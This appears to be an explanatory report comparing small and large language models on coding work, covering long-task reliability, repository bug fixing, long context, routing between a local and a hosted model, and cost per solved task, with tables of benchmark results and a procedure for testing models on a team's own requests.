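These exceptions change the numbers, but returns can still diminish on short tasks while staying large on long ones. Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% adds half a percentage point and doubles the horizon. The next doubling takes a quarter of a point and the one after that an eighth, so progress on a short benchmark would seem to be stopping even as the horizon kept doubling.

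OpenAI's formula for GPT-4's pass rates leads to the same result. In the earlier example, ten times as much training compute replaced the pass rate with its square root. If a model's success rate per step rises from p to √p, it can do 2t steps as reliably as it previously did t, because (√p)^(2t) = p^t. The pass rate in that example rose from 87% to 93% and then to 96%. If each problem were one step in a chain, the 50% horizon would rise from about 5 steps to 10 and then to 19.

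Larger models complete many more steps, but each doubling of the horizon in this example takes ten times as much compute as the one before, so each added step takes more compute as models grow. Sinha and colleagues write that gains from size don't seem to diminish, but they saw this over at most an eightfold range of sizes. The exponential growth METR reports is growth over time, during which developers also improved their methods and spent more on training.

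Reasoning can matter more than size or training compute. Sinha and colleagues gave models several words to add up in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add up even four. DeepSeek-R1, the version of the same model trained to reason, handled more than 100. A small model that reasons may therefore complete longer tasks than a much larger one that answers at once. But when two models from the same family both reasoned, the larger one still completed longer tasks.

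## Working inside a codebase: context, libraries and tools

Fixing a bug in an existing project usually takes many steps, so compounding errors are a problem here too. Unlike in a self-contained task, the model also has to find the relevant code, call functions it may never have seen, keep its changes consistent with the rest of the project, and use tools to read, edit and run files.

### One bug, from report to repair

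One SWE-bench Verified issue concerns xarray, a Python library for scientific data. Its `merge` function combines several datasets, each with a dictionary of attributes such as units of measurement. According to the documentation of xarray, the setting `combine_attrs='override'` copies the first dataset's attributes to the result. In fact, `merge` returned the first dataset's own dictionary, so changing the merged attributes also changed the original ones. A few lines of Python reproduce the mistake:

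```python
first = {"units": "kelvin"}

merged = first                # the bug: one dictionary, two names
merged["units"] = "celsius"   # first["units"] is now "celsius" too

merged = dict(first)          # the repair: a separate copy
```

In a self-contained version of this task, the prompt would show the faulty function and the model would only have to make it return a copy, but in the repository the model must first find the function. *SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) includes the record of a very small model that solved the issue in 25 tool calls. Its first command listed recent commits and checked for uncommitted changes, and its second printed lines 480 to 540 of `xarray/core/merge.py`. The first command's output could hardly have revealed that location, so the model must have got it from the issue or from training. When a bug report describes only a symptom, as many do, the model has to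 search thousands of files for a name or an error message.

After finding the code, the model must work out what the code should do. The documentation lists five settings for `combine_attrs`, and only the description of "override" explains what should happen here. The fix must not break the other four settings or any other part of the library that calls the same function.

The model also has to use its tools correctly. Chai's models worked through OpenHands, an open-source agent program. Together AI's *coderforge preview* lists OpenHands' four main tools, which run commands, edit files, record thoughts and end the task. To edit a file, the model must exactly quote the text it is replacing, or the edit fails.

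This issue is easier than most because the report suggests returning a copy of the dictionary. But neither the report nor the documentation explains that giving a Python dictionary a second name doesn't copy it, so the model has to have learned that in training.

### Small models trained only on agents' work

Developers can also train a model on records of agents working in codebases. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses records that preserve what an agent saw and did, some of them from real tool use and test runs. Chai trained small models from random weights using only records of coding agents and other tool use. Each model trained for one pass over about 1.76 million records, or roughly 63 to 65 billion tokens.

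Chai's method is a form of distillation, because other models, presumably much larger, wrote the commands and edits in those records. Together AI, for example, used Qwen3-Coder-480B to generate 258,000 records of this kind and kept the 155,000 that passed the tests. Chai describes the method as training without a teacher because no larger model guided the small ones directly.

Chai compared two recipes. The ordinary one used a standard Qwen3 design. The improved one used a newer architecture, a different way of splitting text into tokens, and other changes that had helped in earlier trials. The table shows how many of 91 SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved. The model sizes exclude embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Including embeddings, the smallest model under the improved recipe has 56.3 million parameters.

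| Parameters without embeddings | Ordinary recipe | Improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 22.8 million | 0 | 3 |
| about 340 million | 15 | 23 |
| about 905 million | 25 | 34 |

Under both training recipes, the larger models solved more tasks. This comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well, because models with the same recipe were trained on the same text. The recipe mattered almost as much as size. With the improved recipe, a model with 341 million parameters came within two tasks of a model 2.7 times its size trained with the ordinary one.

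Scores would be lower on the full benchmark, because Chai chose the 91 tasks on the basis that at least three models had solved them in earlier experiments. Each model had only one attempt per task. The standard error of a gap between two of the larger models is about six tasks if their results are independent, so the difference between 23 and 25 tasks solved could easily be chance. The improvement from 340 million to 905 million parameters is more convincing, at 10 more tasks solved under one recipe and 11 more under the other. Chai removed the benchmark's problem statements and reference commits from the training data, but the reference fixes for 31 of the 484 tasks that could run offline still partly overlapped with that data.

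The experiment also offers a way to make validation loss a better predictor of success on real tasks. Chai measured loss only on the commands and edits that agents wrote, and ignored the output they got back. In an earlier experiment, ranking models by ordinary loss on whole records had not matched their ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. The mismatch arose because the records contain so much terminal output, such as test results, which a model can get better at predicting without getting better at choosing the next command.

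### When the right passages come with the question

A small model needs less skill at searching if another program finds the relevant code. Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding*, built such a program for IPPL, a C++ library for particle simulations. It works in three steps:

1. It divides the code and documentation into functions, classes, files and larger modules.
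2. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 14 and 32 billion parameters write explanations of these pieces, and the program stores 8,013 searchable records.
3. When a user asks a question, the program picks a few relevant records and passes them to a model, which writes the answer.

Nobile and colleagues tested seven models on 100 questions about the library. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, and GPT-5.5 scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0. They also ran three of the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the models had to search the codebase themselves. The table gives the average scores.

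| Model | Passages supplied | Searching through Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.720 | 0.520 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.685 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.665 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.795 | – |
| Qwen3.5 32B | 0.765 | – |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.710 | – |

With the passages supplied, the best model had 9 billion parameters and beat a 31-billion-parameter model from another family. The smaller models did better in both Qwen families, but by no more than about one standard error. Size therefore made no clear difference once every model had the same passages, and these results don't establish that smaller models are better at this work.

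The two Qwen2.5 models did much worse when they had to search. Nobile and colleagues argue that Claude Code relies on a strong model to decide which files to open, and that small models gather less useful material. However, Gemma 4 12B did almost as well when it had to search, so size can't be the whole explanation. It is newer, and in this experiment it had a context of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the Qwen2.5 models. An agent that opens one file after another can soon fill 32,000 tokens. The researchers did not run the 9- and 31-billion-parameter models in Claude Code, so it is unclear whether the smaller one would have kept its lead.

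The small models' success also depended on a 32-billion-parameter model, which summarised the files and modules before the 7- or 9-billion-parameter model answered anything. This arrangement makes sense for a stable codebase that people ask about often, since the preparation happens once. The system only answers questions and does not edit files or run tests, so its results provide little evidence about repairing bugs.

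Training can also outweigh size when models search for relevant code. *CORE-Bench* (2026) tests how well models rank code by its relevance to a request. On one set of Python tasks, training for the job raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's scores on the benchmark's two measures from 18.4 and 49.3 to 27.5 and 61.3, above the 21.9 and 50.9 of an untuned 8-billion-parameter model. With the same kind of training, the larger model regained its lead, scoring 33.7 and 67.4.

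### Fitting the tool to a small model

A developer can also change the agent program to suit a small model. itayinbarr, in *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, tested this with Qwen3.5-9B on the Aider Polyglot benchmark, which has 225 programming exercises in six languages. The model solved 19.11% of them with Aider, an existing coding tool, and an average of 45.56% over two runs with little-coder, which itayinbarr designed for small models.

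Little-coder takes over several decisions that larger models can usually make for themselves:

- It refuses to overwrite an existing file and tells the model to edit the file instead. This happened in about 57% of the exercises.
- It stops the model's reasoning after 2,048 tokens and makes it act. This happened about 0.9 times per exercise.
- It tells the model to read the local instructions before changing any code.
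- It repairs badly formed tool calls and stops the model from repeating an approach that isn't working.
- It adds short notes about tools and algorithms when they seem relevant, up to about 500 tokens per turn.

In one run, the model solved 69 exercises only in little-coder, 11 only in Aider, 32 in both and 113 in neither. A score from one tool can therefore greatly underestimate what a small model can do. But part of the gain probably came from extra computation, because little-coder allows up to 20 turns while Aider makes at most two calls to the model. The notes on algorithms also supply knowledge that the model might lack. itayinbarr did not remove the features one at a time, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

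The 9-billion-parameter model running in little-coder scored higher than some models more than ten times its size scored in Aider. The comparison is uneven because the larger models might also have improved in little-coder. The exercises are also closer to self-contained tasks than to SWE-bench issues, and itayinbarr does not claim that the gain would carry over to real repositories.

### Do larger models cope better with long context?

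A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, but it may start using the text poorly long before that limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines effective context length as the largest context at which a model still meets a chosen standard of reliability on a given kind of work. It cites a 2025 benchmark, LongCodeU, on which nine models became much worse at understanding code beyond 32,000 tokens, although their windows ranged from 128,000 to a million. They had the most trouble with relationships between different pieces of code, which a model needs to understand to make changes across several files.

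*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested Llama models with 8 billion parameters, Mistral models with 7 billion, and some commercial models. Longer inputs made them worse at reasoning, answering questions and coding, even when they could repeat all the relevant evidence exactly. Much of the decline occurred within the first 7,000 tokens.

Comparisons within model families are mixed on whether larger models handle longer contexts better. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) varied the context from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and Qwen3-32B was the most stable model tested, ahead of Qwen3-8B. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on questions that combine facts from several passages. Lengthening the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens lowered GPT-4.1's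 accuracy from 57.5% to 30.5% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 50.5% to 26.0%. GPT-4.1 was ahead at every length, but its lead didn't grow. Each score comes from only 200 questions, so small changes in the lead mean little.

A very large model can lose its advantage over smaller models from other families. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) ranked 26 models on questions about documents. Llama's 405-billion-parameter model fell from 12th place with 32,000 tokens of context to 17th with 128,000, behind several models a fraction of its size.

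Unlike these three studies, *RepoReasoner* (2026) used code, asking models to predict a program's output from passages of its repository. When the passages grew from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 36.0% to 40.3%, probably because the longer selection more often included the code the model needed. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the same size, fell from 40.4% to 37.8%. Larger models generally handled the extra material better, but even DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse.

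So larger models often do better at a given length, but there is little controlled evidence that their advantage grows as the context gets longer. Agents also don't have to read a whole codebase. The xarray model printed 60 lines of the file it needed. *LoCoBench-Agent* (2025) found that leading commercial models understood code about equally well at every length tested, scoring between 0.71 and 0.75. It attributes this to software that compresses and manages what the model has read, but it did not compare small and large models from the same family.

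### What context can't supply

Context is the only reliable source for facts about a private or recently changed project, such as what its functions are called and what they return, because even a larger model can't remember code it has never seen. But the prompt rarely includes everything about the programming language, the command line and popular libraries, so the model must know these things or know when to look them up. Size probably helps more with this general knowledge, because factual knowledge seems to need more parameters than coding skill does. That would also fit the larger Qwen2.5-Coder model's wide lead on SAFIM's library calls.

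Scores by question type for IPPL are broadly consistent with this division. Across the seven models with supplied passages, answers averaged 0.88 on how to use the library's functions and 0.78 on where the code defines something. They averaged 0.55 on the physical or numerical meaning of a method, which often requires outside knowledge, though there were only three of these questions. Answers about building and installing the library scored lowest, at 0.37, even though this information is specific to the project. The program may not have found the right passages, or the models may not have understood them.

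Documentation in the prompt also doesn't fully replace knowledge of the subject. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn something new from the context and apply it. GPT-5.1 did best on long contexts, but it solved only 16.2% of the tasks with more than 32,000 tokens. A model that already knows a library can use it without first learning it from a long manual.

### Is the gap between small and large wider on repository tests?

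If size matters more inside a codebase, a large model should lead a small one from the same family by more on repository tests than on short ones. Qwen's documentation for its 3.5 generation allows a direct comparison. The larger mixture-of-experts model in this table has about 3.5 times the total parameters and about 3.3 times the active parameters of the smaller one.

| Test | 35 billion (3 billion active) | 122 billion (10 billion active) | Lead of the larger model |
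|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (short contest problems) | 74.6 | 78.9 | 4.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repository issues) | 69.2 | 72.0 | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 40.5 | 49.4 | 8.9 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 58.5 | 66.9 | 8.4 |

The lead is wider on command-line work and long documents but narrower on SWE-bench Verified. The family's 397-billion-parameter model shows a similar pattern. It leads the 35-billion model by 9.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 7.0 on SWE-bench Verified, based on the scores in the first section.

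SWE-bench Verified may understate the difference, because some of its tasks reject correct solutions. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) describes the benchmark as saturated for models like GPT-5, so it adds two harder ones. The number of active parameters may also matter. The dense 27-billion-parameter model in the same generation roughly matches the 122-billion model on every test in the table except Terminal-Bench 2, where it scores 41.6.

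In the earlier Qwen3 generation, a small coding model did worse than a much larger general-purpose model on short Python problems but better on repository tasks, probably because Qwen's developers had trained the coding model for agent work. *Multi-LCB* (2026) gives Qwen3-Coder-30B 44.5 on the short problems and the general-purpose Qwen3 instruct model, which has 235 billion parameters, 54.8. On SWE-bench Verified, *InCoder-32B* (2026) gives the small coding model 51.9 and the general model 45.2. Size still made a large difference among the coding models, since Qwen3-Coder-480B scored 67.0 on the same benchmark.

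Newer and harder repository tests also show large effects from both training and size. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes a 276-billion-parameter model that the company made by further training Inkling-Small, an open model of the same size. The table compares both with SWE-2, Cognition's 2.8-trillion-parameter model.

| Test | Inkling-Small (276 billion) | SWE-2 Flash (276 billion) | SWE-2 (2.8 trillion) |
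|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 17.4 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.9 | 20.0 | 27.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 21.5 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 23.8 |

On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the extra training added 42.7 points without changing the number of parameters. The model ten times larger scored 12.9 points above that. On FrontierCode 2.0, the two Cognition models tied. Cognition used an additional training stage for the first time in SWE-2 Flash, the smaller model, so these gaps may understate the benefit of size.

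Small models can learn repository work without learning from a larger model's solutions. In *FrogNano*, Sordoni (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter coding agent using only reinforcement learning in about 1,500 software environments. As the agent improved, the system wrote new tasks at the limit of the agent's current ability.

On 4 December 2026, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. According to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), it beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a previous-generation model with over 100 billion parameters, on six tests, including DeepSWE. Comparing it with a larger Qwen4 model trained in the same way would be a fairer test of what size adds.

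## Choosing a cheaper model

When a team writes code with AI, some requests need only a line or a short function, which a small model often gets right, and others need changes across a whole codebase. The team can send every request to one model, or it can use routing, which means choosing a small or large model for each request.

### What routing costs

In a common arrangement, the small model tries every request and a check passes some of them on to the large model. If c_small and c_large are the costs of one request to each model and e is the share passed on, the expected cost per request is

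c_small + e × c_large

Every request costs c_small, including those that the large model ends up answering. Sending everything straight to the large model costs c_large, so routing saves money if

e < 1 − c_small/c_large

Suppose the small model costs 1 per request, the large one costs 10, and the check sends 42% of requests on to the large model. The average cost is 1 + 0.42 × 10 = 5.2, about half the cost of using the large model alone. Routing would save money as long as fewer than 90% of requests went to the large model. If the small model cost 5, that limit would fall to 50%, and sending on 42% would save only 0.8 per request.

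These formulas leave out wrong answers that nobody notices. Let u be the share of requests that end in an unnoticed error, and h the average cost of the damage from each error. Routing then costs c_small + e × c_large + u_routing × h, and the large model alone costs c_large + u_large × h. Suppose u is 10% with routing and 5% with the large model alone. Routing then costs 5.2 + 0.1h and the large model alone costs 10 + 0.05h. These are equal when h is 96, and the large model alone is cheaper when h is higher.

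If a request to the large model costs one cent, an h of 96 comes to about ten cents, which pays for six seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. Any error that takes longer than that to find and fix reverses the choice in this example.

### How SynConfRoute decides

Thangarajah and colleagues developed a router called SynConfRoute for autocomplete, alongside their comparison of 29 models. It pairs Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, running on the programmer's own computer, with Qwen3-Coder-480B on a server that the whole organization shares. It handles each request in four steps:

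1. The small model writes the missing code.
2. The router computes a confidence score from the average log probability of the first three tokens. If the score is below a threshold, the large model writes the code instead.
3. If the score is high enough, the router inserts the code into the file and runs a parser, a program that checks whether text follows the grammar of a programming language. For Python this takes less than a millisecond.
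4. If the parser rejects the result, the large model writes the code. Otherwise the small model's answer stands.

The router's threshold was chosen on 200 of the single-line Python tasks, and the router was tested on the other 833. Choosing the threshold on only 50 tasks changed the score by at most 0.2 points.

| Strategy | Tasks solved | Requests sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 63.3% | 0% |
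| Large model only | 71.5% | 100% |
| Routing by confidence | 72.5% | 32% |
| Routing by confidence and syntax | 78.9% | 42% |
| Perfect choice for every task | 85.2% | – |

SynConfRoute kept 58% of requests on the programmer's computer and scored 7.4 points higher than the large model alone. Sending more requests to the large model might not have raised the score. When routing used confidence alone, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased the share sent to the large model from 32.4% to 83.8% but lowered the score.

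Thangarajah and colleagues put the saving at 58%, but this leaves out the small model's computation. The large model has 35 billion active parameters, about twelve times as many as the small one. If computation is proportional to active parameters, the routing formula gives the pair about 51% of the large model's computation, a saving of about 49%.

A router can also choose a model before the small model answers, which avoids paying for two answers to one request. Thangarajah and colleagues tried several such methods, and none matched routing by confidence. One scored 66.0%, less than the large model alone. A router that uses only the request can't determine whether the small model will get it right.

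### Why the pair beat its larger member

The published counts and scores are enough to work out how each model would have done on the requests that SynConfRoute kept and on those it passed on:

| Requests | Number | Solved by the small model | Solved by the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the small model | 486 | 397 (82%) | 336 (69%) |
| Passed on | 347 | 130 (37%) | 260 (75%) |
| All | 833 | 527 (63%) | 596 (72%) |

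The large model was better overall but worse on the requests that the router left with the small model. The pair therefore solved 397 + 260 = 657 tasks, 61 more than the large model alone. A pair can beat its stronger model when the two fail on different tasks and the router can partly predict which model will solve a given task. If the small model could solve only tasks that the large one also solved, routing could save money but not raise the score.

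On these tests, 13.7% of tasks were solved only by the small model and 22.0% only by the large model. Most of those that only the small model solved were simple `return` statements that the large model had indented wrongly, for instance by eight spaces instead of four. If an editor could fix all those lines automatically, the large model alone would score about 85% and the pair would no longer score higher, although it would still cost less.

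Routing also saves less when the small model is rarely right. On the harder SAFIM tasks where the small model solved almost nothing, the router sent 96% to 98% of requests on to the large model. If the small model costs 1 per request and the large model costs 10, routing costs 10.6 to 10.8 per request, compared with 10 for the large model alone. On C++ library calls, all 52 of the small model's answers failed the syntax check, so every request would have cost 11. A team that can recognize such requests in advance would save money by sending them straight to the large model.

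### Wrong code that parses

On the 833 test tasks, the small model was confident but wrong 166 times. The parser rejected 77 of these answers (46%) and accepted the other 89 (54%). It never rejected a correct one. A parser checks only the form of a program, as this example shows:

```python
import ast

start = "def average(values):\n    total = sum(values)\n"

ast.parse(start + "    return total / (len(values)")  # SyntaxError
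ast.parse(start + "    return total // len(values)")  # accepted, but wrong
```

The first ending lacks a closing bracket, so Python can't parse it. The second is valid Python, but `//` rounds the result down, so the average of 1 and 2 comes out as 1. Rejecting it requires knowing what the function is for. Thangarajah and colleagues also tried type checkers and linters, which look for suspicious patterns in code, but found nothing that improved the router without rejecting correct answers.

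The 89 remaining errors are 18% of the answers that the router kept. A programmer who reads each suggested line before accepting it will catch many of them, but an automated system that uses the code unread will not, so h in the formula can be large there. The pair made fewer errors in total than the large model, but that doesn't guarantee fewer unnoticed errors, because a wrong operator is harder to notice than a badly indented line.

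### Small, cheap and fast are different things

In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, a mixture-of-experts model that runs its middle layers three times for every token. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model has 26.4 billion parameters, of which 3.4 billion are active for each token, and that repeating the layers brings the number of parameter uses per token to 5.4 billion. The model needs about 20 gigabytes of memory. The repetition improves reasoning but doesn't help the model store more facts.

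Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) compares Inkling 2 Mini with two other models on the testing company's Intelligence Index, which covers more than coding.

| Model | Total parameters | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 | 152,000 | $0.59 | 9.0 |
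| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 | 110,000 | $3.53 | 38.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 28 | – | $0.15 | – |

Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B are almost the same size and have the same score, but one costs six times as much per task as the other. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI hosts, scores higher than both and costs a quarter as much as the cheaper of the two. Buyers can't tell much about what a model will cost from its parameter count or from whether it is small enough to run on a laptop.

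Computation per task depends on both the number of tokens a model writes and the number of parameters it uses for each one. Inkling 2 Mini writes 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B but uses a fifth as many parameters per token. Qwen therefore needs about 3.6 times as much computation per task, though Artificial Analysis puts the figure at 2.8. The price gap is wider than either estimate because price also depends on how efficiently the host runs the model and how much profit it takes.

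Input tokens also add to the cost. At Thinking Machines Lab's price of $0.50 per million output tokens, Inkling 2 Mini's 152,000 output tokens cost about 8 cents. The other 51 cents must come mostly from input, since an agent resends its instructions and earlier steps to the model on every turn. Shortening the input may therefore save more money than switching models.

Smaller models aren't always faster, either. In the autocomplete experiments, the 480-billion-parameter model answered in 0.17 seconds, while the dense 32-billion-parameter model took 0.70 seconds on the same hardware. Thangarajah and colleagues credit the larger model's mixture-of-experts design, but the two models have about the same number of active parameters, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. SynConfRoute is slightly slower on average than sending everything to the large model. The small model takes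 0.15 seconds and an escalated request takes 0.32, for an average of 0.22. These figures leave out network delays, which would favour the local model.

### Cost per solved task

A model with a low price per attempt can still be expensive to use if most attempts fail. The cost per solved task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

Amazon published both a solve rate and a cost for Ergo, an open model it released on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo solved 65.4% of them, at an average of $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon said Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast as Opus at a tenth of the cost, which would put Opus at about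 $14.10 per task.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | $1.41 | 65.4% | $2.16 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $1.58 | 58.6% | $2.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about $14.10 | 85.3% | about $16.50 |

Ergo's tenfold cost advantage shrinks to less than eightfold per solved task. The Rundown AI advises teams to include retries and human review, and review can change the result. If a person checks every attempt at a cost of r dollars, the cost per solved task is (1.41 + r)/0.654 for Ergo and (14.10 + r)/0.853 for Opus. Opus becomes cheaper when r exceeds about $40, or 40 minutes of work at $60 an hour. If nobody checks, Ergo leaves an extra 19.9 failures per hundred tasks, and Opus becomes cheaper once an unnoticed failure costs more than about $64.

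Cost per solved task also leaves out the unsolved tasks. Ergo fails on about a third of all tasks, and earlier experiments with repeated sampling suggest that it would fail many of these again. If reliable tests can identify the failures, a team can give those tasks to Opus. The average cost is then $1.41 + 0.346 × $14.10, or about $6.30 per task, less than half the cost of using Opus alone. The pair would solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone, because Opus would attempt every task that Ergo failed.

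The right model depends on the task. On DeepSWE, a public software engineering test, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus, 74.2% to 71.3%, according to Amazon. On Amazon's own set of very long tasks, Opus led by 60.1% to 20.5%. If Opus still cost ten times as much per attempt on those tasks, it would cost only about 3.4 times as much per solved task, but Ergo would leave about four in five tasks unsolved.

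A team's own saving may also differ from the advertised one. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien ran both models once on an agent that turns a podcast transcript into a summary with links. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, so Ergo was three to five times cheaper. Both took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo returned 20 verified links and Opus 32, so Ergo was only two to three times cheaper per link. One run on a non-programming task is weak evidence about code, but it shows how much the ratio can vary between tasks. Bien found that Opus's list prices on Amazon's cloud service were only four times Ergo's for input and under seven times for output. A tenfold cost difference on Amazon's coding tasks therefore suggests that Ergo also used fewer tokens there, whereas on Bien's task it wrote 23% more than Opus.

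### Small models inside agents

An agent calls a language model many times during one job, and many of those calls are simple. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models should handle most of these calls. The paper counts a model as small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant under roughly 10 billion parameters.

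Belcak and colleagues base their case for small models on the fact that most of an agent's calls repeat a narrow job, such as sorting a request into one of four categories or filling in a tool's arguments. These jobs need a consistent output format more than general knowledge. They say that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and that adapting it to a job takes only a few hours on a graphics processor, with the agent's own records as training examples. For three open-source agents, they estimate that small models could take over 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls. They based these estimates on their judgement of how the agents work, not on measurements.

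Belcak and colleagues also answer the objection that, under scaling laws, a large model must always do better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that scaling-law studies hold the architecture fixed and leave out fine-tuning for a particular job, and that a small model can be given more time to reason. These points are sound, but a team can fine-tune a large model too, and the larger model kept a lead when researchers trained both sizes for code search or programming contests. Belcak and colleagues need only the weaker claim that the small model is good enough for a given call, and that has to be tested on the call itself.

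Belcak and colleagues' cost argument is weaker. A company that hosts one large model for thousands of customers can keep its processors busy, while a team's private model may sit idle most of the day. The team also needs people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept this objection as valid and call the question open. For example, a processor that rents for $2 an hour costs about $1,460 a month. If a hosted model charges one cent per request, the team needs 146,000 requests a month to break even, before paying for maintenance. The low price of GPT-6 Luna also suggests that a hosted model may be cheaper.

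Privacy can matter more than price. In a letter published by NVIDIA, Alexei Novikov writes that many financial institutions can't use models hosted by others, because of personal data and banking secrecy. This is a reason to run a model in-house, but an organization with enough hardware could run a large one. A small model can run on the programmer's own machine, which keeps the code there. SynConfRoute still sends the other 42% of requests off that machine, though they stay within the organization.

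*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) tested the argument on a working home-automation agent. The study divided the agent's calls into five types and gave nine models the same 280 cases, using the agent's real prompts. The table compares the best all-round local model, which uses about 4 billion parameters at a time, with Anthropic's hosted Claude Sonnet 5.

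| Type of call | Cases | Gemma 4 26B (local) | Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize what the user wants | 36 | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Choose a type of action | 28 | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Control devices | 116 | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Write code | 50 | 80.0% | 100.0% |

Only the gap in writing code was statistically significant. The programs were short, but they had to follow the unusual rules of the agent's own framework, which the prompt explained. The local model matched the hosted ones where ordinary Python was enough and failed mostly on the framework's unusual rules. There were too few cases to show that the models were equal on the other types of task. On controlling devices, for example, Claude did better in all five cases where the two models differed.

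In a live trial, Kasnesis and colleagues used a hosted model only for planning and code writing and ran everything else locally. This gave 39 successes out of 43, the same as hosting everything, at 28% of the cost. Running everything locally gave 35. The saving was large because device control had accounted for 81% of the hosted cost in the earlier test. The device-control prompt listed every device in the building and averaged 28,000 tokens, but a local model handled it well. Routing by type of call needs no confidence score, because the agent already knows which type it is about to make. However, it can't send an unusually hard case of an easy type to the hosted model.

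Small models can fail completely when they have to run the whole agent. *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025) tested two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in four coding-agent programs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One combination of model and program solved 4% of the tasks and the other seven solved none, often because the model repeated the same step. The program that used the least energy used about a ninth as much as the one that used the most, but it solved nothing. These were general models from 2025. Chai's even smaller models, trained on agents' records, solved some tasks from the same benchmark, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

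### A test on the team's own tasks

A published score can suggest which models to try, but a team can learn more from a few hundred of its own requests:

1. **Collect real requests.** Take recent ones with their original prompts and surrounding code, remove personal data, and sort them by type, such as autocomplete, short functions and repository bugs.
2. **Write the checks first.** Decide what counts as success before seeing any answers. Confirm that the checks accept a known good solution and reject some deliberately broken ones.
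3. **Run every model on the same requests.** Use the prompt format and coding tool that suit each model. Record input and output tokens, time, price and the number of retries.
4. **Compare the models request by request.** For each type, count the requests that only one of them solved.
5. **Work out the cost per accepted result.** Include the time people spend checking answers and an estimate of what an unnoticed error would cost.
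6. **Set the routing rule.** Choose any confidence threshold on one part of the requests and measure its effect on the rest.
7. **Try it on live work.** Start with a small share of requests, and have someone check a random sample of the answers that the router accepted.

In step 4, a small sample can be misleading. If the small model alone solves 4 out of 100 requests and the large model alone solves 12, chance could still explain the difference. The team could collect more requests of that type, or keep using the large model for them until the evidence is clearer.

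The live trial can reveal problems that testing calls separately would miss. In the home-automation trial, some correctly written programs failed because a framework function always returned an empty list. The random sample in step 7 also provides an estimate of the rate of unnoticed errors, which most published comparisons leave out. The sample has to be reasonably large, because even if a reviewer checks 60 accepted answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%.
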